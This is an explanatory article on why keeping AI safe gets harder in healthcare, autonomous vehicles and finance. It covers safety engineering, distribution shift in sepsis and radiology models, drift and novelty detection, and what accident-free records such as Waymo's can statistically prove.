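# Why AI safety becomes harder as systems are integrated into healthcare, autonomous vehicles and other essential services

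## What changes when AI becomes part of an essential service

An essential service is one that people cannot readily do without, such as healthcare, transport, energy, water, finance or emergency response. Artificial intelligence (AI) is used in most of them. Software analyses medical scans, steers cars, forecasts demand on power grids and checks bank payments for fraud. Much of this software is built with machine learning. Engineers collect examples of a task, such as thousands of scans labelled with doctors' diagnoses, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers fit the examples, so nobody writes the rules the model uses to distinguish a tumour from a shadow.

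Many essential services depend on safety-critical systems. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines these as engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Ventilators and power grid control systems fit this definition. A bank's payment system does not, although a city would be in serious trouble if nobody could buy food for a week. Finance is therefore an essential service that is mostly outside the engineering tradition developed around aircraft and reactors.

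### Three roles for AI in a service

How much an error matters depends heavily on what the service lets the AI do. It may advise, act under supervision, or act alone.

Some AI systems used in surgery are advisory. They label organs in the surgeon's camera image and track the instruments, which the National Academies committee counts among the main uses of machine learning in the operating theatre. The surgeon still makes the cut and can ignore a wrong label. Electricity demand forecasts work in much the same way, since grid operators decide what to do with them.

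Cars are a familiar example of AI that acts while a person supervises. The standards body SAE International maintains a scale that divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay engaged and ready to take over. Tesla sells many cars with this kind of driver assistance. US regulators opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Tesla vehicles after 58 reports of traffic violations, according to *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele et al., 2026), a literature review for the engineering-safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation.

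A Level 4 car can drive without human intervention, but only within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads and weather its engineers designed it for. Driverless taxis are Level 4. The closest surgical example in the committee's study is still experimental. Researchers demonstrated flexible needles that steer automatically inside live pigs.

For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms about AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% use agents to support human decisions, 46% let agents act within preset rules, 22% let them act but require a person's approval for certain steps, and only 2% have agents with broad autonomy, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).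 These shares overlap because one firm may run several kinds of agent. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs are among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. The survey sample is small and the firms describe themselves, but the pattern is fairly clear. AI in this sector mostly advises, and where it acts, it usually does so within limits that people have set.

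### How engineers made such systems safe before machine learning

The National Academies committee divides conventional safety engineering into eight steps, from hazard analysis to certification. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, can illustrate these steps.

Engineers designing a medical pump begin by listing hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, the pump might run too fast, or its battery might die while porters move the patient between wards. For each hazard, the engineers ask what could cause it and how bad the result would be.

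Engineers then need a numerical target for risk. The National Academies committee, adapting international standards, defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, which is never zero. Engineers have to agree on that level with companies, regulators and the public, because they cannot derive it from physics. The level also varies with the setting. For example, an air force may accept a risk in an aircraft that an airline would refuse in the same model. After setting the target for the whole system, engineers divide it among the parts. One common scheme has four safety integrity levels. A traffic light might need the lowest, while flight controls that transmit the pilot's commands electronically need the highest.

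Few parts are reliable enough on their own, so the design includes redundancy, or more than one way of doing the same job. Suppose a flow sensor misses one overdose in 10,000. If a second sensor has the same failure rate, the chance that both miss an overdose is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. This calculation holds only if the two sensors fail independently, and much of safety engineering depends on that condition. The design also needs a fallback for when the system cannot continue normally. For example, the pump might close a clamp and sound an alarm for the nurse.

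Last, the engineers verify the machine against a written specification. A tester can check a requirement such as "If the measured flow exceeds the set flow by 10% for two seconds, close the clamp." For simple software, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the code meets such a requirement in every case. Validation is a separate step, because a pump may follow its specification exactly and still be wrong for a premature baby. After the pump enters service, the engineers keep monitoring it and document each change. In many industries, they also write a safety case, which sets out the full argument and evidence that the machine is safe.

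In 2022, the fatality risk for commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who took one flight every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

### What machine learning takes away

A self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, but nobody can describe what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixel brightness, which is why developers use machine learning. The conventional process starts to fail here because its last step no longer has a written specification to check against. According to the National Academies committee, the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples.

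Such a specification is always incomplete, because engineers cannot collect every possible camera image together with every possible laser scan of the same street. They have to assume that an input between two known examples should get an answer that falls sensibly between the answers for those examples. Some models do not behave that way. The committee mentions a model for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. It fitted its examples well because nothing in them ruled out snow as a clue.

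The errors also have a different character. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which in the ordinary case is an average of the mistakes over all the examples:

average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example N) ÷ N

If wheelchair users appear in one of every 10,000 examples, they carry one ten-thousandth of the weight in an algorithm's average accuracy. The algorithm can then raise that average by handling adults on foot slightly better and wheelchair users much worse, even if the code contains no errors. Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers have generally cared about average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially when the stakes are high (Frueh, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, 2025).

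This would be easier to manage if engineers could inspect the model for gaps, but the committee judged that they could not do so for large neural networks (models with millions or billions of adjustable numbers). Mathematical proofs exist for some narrow kinds of disturbance, such as small changes to the pixels of an image, but the methods do not scale to large networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, which covers only the cases somebody thought to include.

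Fallbacks also become less reliable. A car allowed to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in clear weather, has to detect fog before it can hand over control or stop. If it detects fog with a camera and a learned model, that check can make the same kinds of mistakes it is supposed to catch.

### From 97% to one in a billion

The National Academies committee, chaired by the engineer George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, published its study in October 2025, using evidence up to the end of 2024. Its central finding is that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, which the two communities have to reconcile. It also called for new standards and tests. To show how far apart the fields are, the committee compared the best image-recognition program's score on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph,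 with a common requirement for safety-critical systems. The program classifies 97.0% of the pictures correctly, while the requirement is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close that gap.

The contrast is memorable but a little loose. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) reported the 97.0% for a model that had five guesses at each picture. The model's top guess was right 84.3% of the time. A 2019 score is also a poor guide to what vision systems can do in 2026.

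The larger difficulty is the units. The 97% is a rate per image. Engineers usually state a target like 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, though the committee attaches no unit to it. Getting from one to the other takes at least this much:

dangerous failures per hour = images per hour × errors per image × share of errors that lead to danger

Suppose a car's camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. An error rate of 3% means 1,080 wrong labels an hour. Most of them will not matter. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and a car that mistakes a terrier for a spaniel should still brake. A mistake in one image may also be gone in the next. But a pedestrian in an unusual costume may fool the model in every image for several seconds. These differences affect the third factor, the share of wrong labels that lead to a dangerous failure, which the ImageNet score does not measure. For the car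 to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, that share would have to be around one in a trillion. Good engineering may or may not achieve this, and the only way to find out is to measure the whole car. One of the committee's two numbers is an average that one community reports over a fixed collection of pictures, and the other is a rate of dangerous failure in use that another community promises, so the ratio between them should not be treated as a measurement.

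The committee argued that engineers should design systems that meet the target even though their learned components cannot. A car can carry radar and lidar (a laser scanner) for when camera recognition fails. A component can also report how uncertain it is, so that a car facing an unidentified object 100 metres ahead slows down, moves closer and tries again to identify it. According to Frueh, Dietterich wanted guardrails that detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup.

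This is a good reply, and the same reasoning explains how two mediocre flow sensors can make one excellent one. How well it holds depends on the safeguards. Radar helps to the extent that it fails at different times from the camera. A component's reported uncertainty helps if it is high when the component is likely to be wrong, which engineers can check only on data that resemble what the component will meet. The National Academies committee conceded that the validity of novelty detectors, which look for things unlike anything in the training data, rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment.

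### The claim and the case against it

An AI system that fails needs a safe state to fall back to. A car can often pull over, but a ventilator or a city's electricity supply cannot simply stop. This is one reason to think that safety becomes harder as AI moves from testing into services people depend on. Another is that an emergency department takes whoever arrives, so it cannot limit its patients to those who resemble the training examples. And once staff and budgets have adjusted to a tool, it may no longer be possible to return to the old way of working.

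Keeping AI safe can become harder even when the service using it becomes less dangerous. A hospital might lose fewer patients after adopting AI and still find it harder than before to notice errors, to cope when the software fails, or to show that the next version is safe. The claim that AI makes essential services more dangerous is stronger and needs different evidence. Testing it requires a comparison with the same service without AI, where tired doctors and distracted drivers also make mistakes.

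A serious argument against even the weaker claim is that essential services are the best places to put an unreliable component. They already have the habits that produced the jet record, and their tasks are often narrow. A model that labels organs in one type of operation has far less to get wrong than a chatbot that will discuss anything. Pappas said that safety engineers "restrict the domain to achieve a certain safety performance", whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. Surgeons and grid operators are also trained in their work, unlike most users of a consumer app. Some uses of AI also protect people. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists more effective fraud detection first among the benefits to consumers.

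Coldicutt and colleagues partly support this argument. They found that AI in engineered systems faces significantly more scrutiny than AI in consumer products or general office software. But they concluded that general-purpose models, which perform many tasks and were not built for one stated use, are likely to make infrastructure risks too complex for current assurance methods to handle. They also concluded that measurable safety gains often come with new harms. Their 333 sources include news reports and social media posts as well as academic work, so "often" reflects their interpretation of those sources rather than a measured rate.

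A service can also have mature practices only on paper. DIGIT reports that in the British survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI. Only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and a similar share reported reviewing them periodically.

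## Why a tested model fails in a new place or a later year

Services need to keep monitoring a model because a test result holds only for conditions like those of the test. Engineers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same hospitals, scanners and years. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that this was the most common check in the studies it reviewed, and warned that it can make a model look better than it is.

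Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build a model and the data it meets in use. When the difference develops over time at one site, engineers usually call it drift. The data have two parts that can change:

p(input, answer) = p(input) × p(answer | input)

Here p(input) is how often each kind of input turns up, and p(answer | input) is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. If a hospital starts treating more elderly patients, p(input) changes, but the same X-ray still points to the same diagnosis. A model can still work well if its training data included enough elderly patients. A change in p(answer | input) is worse, because it makes the old answers wrong for familiar inputs. At an unmarked junction in France, drivers must give way to traffic from the right. Britain has no such rule, so a model that learned to predict other drivers' behaviour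 in France would make mistakes at a British junction that looked much the same.

### Where the differences come from

The people who use a service may differ from those in the training data. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) includes records of a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments in the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The model made 2.9 million predictions in eight months. For evening appointments, it predicted an average no-show risk of 31.7%, but 58.5% of patients missed them. Women's health accounted for 42% of evening appointments but only 6% of others, so the evening patients were probably unlike most of the patients in the training data. Evening appointments produced only 0.07% of the predictions, so this error hardly affects the model's overall score. An empty slot in a clinic does little harm, but a model could make the same kind of error about a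 rare type of patient in intensive care, or about cyclists when a company moves its self-driving cars to a city with many more of them.

New equipment can change the data even when the patients stay the same. Five radiology societies warned in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024) that new scanners and imaging protocols alter the images a model receives. In blood testing, a new batch of reagent or a new analyser can have the same effect, according to *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026). New software can also change the data. The University Hospital of Bern's two intensive care models were trained on data from patients admitted up to 2018, and in 2024 the hospital replaced its data management system. *A global log for medical AI* describes how researchers had to match the new system's data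 fields to the models' inputs again. They then tested the models on records from the new system and ran them silently, with no alerts to doctors, before starting a clinical trial.

Hospitals also differ in what they record and how often. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, moved a model between intensive care records from Boston and Amsterdam. Septic shock is the most severe form of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The researchers scored the model by its AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case than to a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

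| Training data | AUROC in Boston | AUROC in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Amsterdam | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Blood urea measurements were missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data. The laboratory results that were most useful for prediction at one hospital were much less useful at the other, while the usefulness of vital signs such as heart rate varied less. Training on both sets of records recovered much of the lost performance, though each hospital still did best with a model trained on its own data. Some of the gap comes from the databases rather than the hospitals. For example, the Amsterdam database gives ages only in bands to protect patients' privacy.

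A model may also have learned a shortcut, like the snow behind the bears. For example, people with enlarged hearts are more likely to have a pacemaker, so a model could learn to look for the pacemaker and then miss an enlarged heart in someone without one. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) left out X-rays that showed such devices when they trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts. This works when somebody has thought of the false clue in advance. Tools that show which part of an image led to an answer can reveal other false clues, but the National Academies committee considered them too labour-intensive to use at scale.

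Diseases change as well, sometimes within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from a sepsis model made by the hospital record software company Epic Systems. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Total daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The researchers did not check how many alerts were right. Some of the extra alerts may have been accurate, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

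### When the condition is rarer

Alarms can become less reliable even if a model handles each kind of patient exactly as well as before. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the patients who have a condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the others alone. The share of its alarms that are true also depends on prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition:

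share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 10% have the condition, 100 have it and 900 don't. The model flags 80 of the 100 and 90 of the 900, so 80 of its 170 alarms are true, or about 47%. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 2% have the condition, the same model flags 16 of the 20 who have it and 98 of the 980 who don't, so only 16 of its 114 alarms are true, or about 14%.

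Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which tested a revised version of Epic's model in a system of nine US hospitals. The AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.90 at every type of hospital. The model's average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all possible alert thresholds, varied more. It was 0.25 at the academic hospitals, where 3.9% of visits involved sepsis, and 0.12 at the small critical access hospitals, where 0.9% did. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so a small hospital that checked only the AUROC would not expect the higher share of false alarms.

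### The Epic sepsis model from 2021 to 2026

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The best-known external validation, or test on patients from outside the developer's own data, is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It used past records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It generated alerts in 18% of stays (6,971) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709). Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model caught only 183 sepsis cases in which doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

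Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. Karandeep Singh, one of the University of Michigan researchers who found lower accuracy, gave two reasons for the difference in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built like this partly learns to predict what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and removed scores that came after a doctor had acted.

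The move to a new hospital is therefore only one of several causes of the drop to 0.63. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients, the revised model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. The 2021 study is good evidence that Epic's published figure was a poor guide for Michigan, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when it moves.

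Epic released the revised model in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The revised model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, which ran in the background on the same patients. It was clearly better, but all four systems had retrained it, so the study cannot separate the effect of a better design from that of local training. The figures may also be slightly too high, because the alerts were live and could have influenced which patients doctors tested for infection. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

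Results still differed widely across the four systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 13% to 26%, and differences in how common sepsis was don't fully explain that range. Sepsis was more than twice as common in the Michigan visits (4.1%) as at MetroHealth in Cleveland (1.8%), but only 13% of Michigan's alarms were true, compared with 20% of MetroHealth's. The model's specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Michigan's hospital takes more complex cases, and many of its patients without sepsis probably have similar signs of illness to those with it. The worked example above held specificity fixed, but it often changes when a model moves between hospitals.

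Some models perform well in new places. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a model from Duke Health on 205,005 visits to four community emergency departments run by another organisation and found an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. Emergency departments may be an easier setting. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. A model can therefore face a distribution shift when it moves to another department of the same hospital. Scores based on fixed rules have this problem too. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared services inside one hospital and found that machine-learning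 models maintained their performance across them better than those scores did.

### Noticing drift after installation

The most direct way to notice drift is to compare predictions with what happened. Engineers can track how often the model is right. They can also check its calibration: about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk should develop the condition. Both checks need outcomes. A self-driving car that predicts a pedestrian's path can compare it with the true path a few seconds later, as the National Academies committee pointed out. Outcomes take longer to arrive in hospitals. The radiology societies said in their joint statement that a hospital cannot calculate a model's sensitivity in real time, and suggested comparing the model's answers with the radiologist's final report, which may also be wrong.

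*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) includes an experiment on the effects of this delay. The simulated service received 300 new cases a day, and an alarm was set to sound when the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm sounded soon after the decline began. When outcomes arrived a week late, the alarm sounded about a week late. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health, it had not sounded by the time the simulation ended. Other shifts may be over before anyone can study them, such as the storms, floods and heatwaves during which the AUROC of Mount Sinai's appointment model fell by as much as 0.084.

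Outcomes can take a long time to become known, so engineers also monitor inputs. They compare recent data with older data and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed. A detector that compared both the images and the model's outputs did pick up the change in the data, though with a delay.

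It is unclear which signal was better. The detector may have picked up a harmless change, which *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes as a known drawback of input monitoring. But an average can also hide problems. When Kore and colleagues created artificial shifts, the scores for individual diseases changed more than the averages did. A hospital that gets an input alert still has to collect correct diagnoses for some recent cases to find out whether the model has become worse.

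Input monitoring also needs a lot of data. With 4,000 X-rays, the detector could identify a 40% increase in the proportion of male patients. With 500, it identified none of the increases the researchers tried. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

Monitoring inputs for drift also produces false alarms. Suppose a hospital tests 22 inputs every day and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. If the inputs vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68% a day. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared five detectors on a public dataset about incomes and found that this correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made real drift harder to detect. One of the detectors gave frequent false alarms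 whenever it had fewer than about 200 records.

A monitor can both raise false alarms and miss a real decline in performance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tracked 22 inputs, and some alerts appeared before any drift had begun. When precision then fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, none of the monitors that worked without outcome data gave a reliable signal.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Drift monitors compare batches of data. Novelty detectors, also called out-of-distribution detectors, instead examine one input at a time, so that a person can take over the unfamiliar ones. A well-known method, the Mahalanobis score, uses the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes an image:

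distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of internal numbers for the new image, μ is the average of these lists over the training images, and Σ measures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Because the formula divides by Σ, a difference counts for little in directions where the training images vary a lot.

Anthony and colleagues trained a model to classify skin growths as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink marks. They then checked whether detectors meant to flag unfamiliar images would flag photographs with ink on the skin. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Most people would expect black ink to be easier to detect, since red ink looks more like the reddish growths in the training photographs. The researchers attribute this result to colour differences lying mostly in directions where the training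 images already varied, so the score gave them little weight. Most of the 40 methods they tested on seven benchmarks did significantly worse when the mark's colour differed from that of the area the model was trained to examine.

A hospital that tested its detector with red ink would therefore overestimate how well it works. The researchers reduced the problem for several methods by removing the directions most sensitive to colour, but a blind spot has to be known before anyone can correct it. Detectors do catch crude differences. Colour charts that covered more than a tenth of the photograph were easy to detect in any colour.

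*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects more broadly that many detectors rely on a classifier's own uncertainty, even though a classifier learns only to tell its training categories apart. For example, a classifier trained on X-rays of pneumonia and healthy lungs might be confident about a new disease that shows strong signs of pneumonia, but uncertain about a mild case of ordinary pneumonia. The detector would then flag the familiar disease and miss the new one. This is a convincing reason not to treat confidence as proof that an input is familiar.

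### What local checking costs a small hospital

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommended that every hospital test the sepsis model on its own patients, which is called local validation. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach for radiology, in which departments would buy broadly trained models, test them on representative local data, adjust the alert threshold if necessary and keep monitoring. The advice is sensible, but a small hospital may have too few patients to follow it.

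The two critical access hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, or about 51 each. If a model caught 60% of 51 cases, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the hospital could not tell whether the model catches half of all cases or 70% of them. Retraining would be even harder. The nine-hospital system trained its version of the model on about 250,000 visits, and the two small hospitals together would need about ten years to collect that many at their recorded rate. Fewer visits might be enough, but ten-year-old records would introduce another distribution shift.

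Recalibration is cheaper. A common method, Platt scaling, adjusts only two numbers, a and b:

corrected risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The National Academies committee noted that methods like this need very little data. They can correct a model that overestimates everyone's risk, but they normally leave patients ranked in the same order of risk, so they cannot raise the AUROC. The Amsterdam model's AUROC in Boston would still be about 0.60.

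Staff and computers are also expensive. *Paying for clinical AI* (2026) describes a case where running AI locally required salaries above $100,000 a year and servers costing more than $200,000. Another health system needed a team of ten to support a single AI tool for 2,400 clinicians. These are general running costs rather than the price of a validation study, but a validation study needs people with similar skills. Several studies in the rural health review reported that rural hospitals lacked such staff, as well as infrastructure and money.

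Small hospitals could share the work. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI programme already monitors how algorithms perform in real use. Pooling results from many small hospitals would provide enough cases to measure a model's sensitivity properly, although a pooled figure could hide a problem at one hospital, just as Mount Sinai's overall score hid one in its evening appointments.

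## What operating records can and cannot prove about rare accidents

A hospital with 51 sepsis cases can measure a model's sensitivity only roughly, but it can wait for more cases. The rate of rare accidents is harder to measure, because even a long record may contain none. How much an accident-free record proves depends mainly on its length.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of causing an accident in every trial, where a trial may be an hour, a mile or an operation, and no trial affects the next. The chance of n trials in a row without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well is the one that makes this chance 5%:

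(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. With any higher p, at least one accident would have happened more than 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3 ÷ n as the 95% upper bound on the rate, a shortcut they call the rule of three. If a surgical robot completes 300 operations without a serious error, its makers can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. They cannot claim a lower limit from that record, even if the true rate is one in a million.

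The same formula gives the operating time needed to verify a target. Showing that dangerous failures occur at a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Running day and night, one machine would need roughly 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 10,000 machines would need about 34 years. Any accident during that time increases the hours required, because the upper bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n after one accident and about 7.8 ÷ n after three.

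In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. The national rate varies from year to year, but any rate between 1.0 and 1.4 would require about 210 million to 300 million miles. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. That would take a hundred cars about 500 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour.

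### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

Engineers had already debated this for aircraft. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained why a target as strict as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is reasonable. Even if a critical system meets that target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one failure of that system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

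In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years to see a failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the problem, in which programmers fix each bug they find, record how long the next one takes to appear, and extrapolate the trend to predict how reliable the program has become. They fitted such a trend to data from six experimental programs. For one program, the trend implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

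Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, testers had run the system for 22 times the average time they then expected before the next failure. After 130 failures, they had run it for 70 times the expected time. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and the bugs that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

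These papers were about proving reliability before a system enters service. Littlewood and Strigini did not think the difficulty of doing this made numerical targets meaningless. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they later said that an operator could deploy such software with limited confidence, decline to deploy it, or openly accept a looser target during its early years. Driverless taxis went into service with much less than 275 million miles behind them, and their record has accumulated since.

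### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Through March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver and had 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused a serious injury or death, compared with a human benchmark of 0.23. Waymo's newer figures run through June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
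|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The figures include every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark rate, and those involving cyclists were 86% below it. Among common types of injury crash, the smallest reduction was 48%, for rear-end crashes.

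The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than expected, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count of three has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The interval for crashes with any injury is narrower, about 79% to 85%, because it is based on around 180 Waymo crashes. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles was for detecting a small improvement in a very rare outcome. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, and Waymo's margin is large, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

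A more serious possibility is that the benchmark is wrong. Waymo's researchers take human crashes from police records and exclude freeways, where Waymo had driven little. They count vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes, because an average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles and each Waymo car is one vehicle. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and have higher crash rates. For crashes with any injury, they also allow for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the method and its results up to 56.7 million miles, and Waymo has applied the method to later mileage.

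The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers on surface streets in the same urban areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The researchers made no assumption about how many crashes people fail to report, so the close agreement on injuries is good evidence that Waymo's result does not come from one statistical choice.

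The two methods agree less well in San Francisco. IIHS found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles there, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo gives extra weight to the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's choice is better suited to the question, but the gap shows how much the percentage for a single city can depend on the comparison. Even against its lower human rate, IIHS found fewer injury crashes for Waymo, at 0.31 per million miles.

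### What is known about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the 50 million miles Waymo's cars drove would have led to about one fatal crash. Average human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none over that distance, so the cars' record is weak evidence about their risk of fatal crashes.

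Waymo has since driven much further, but it does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most about three of the crashes in that count can have been fatal. The count may omit a crash if Waymo could not obtain the police report.

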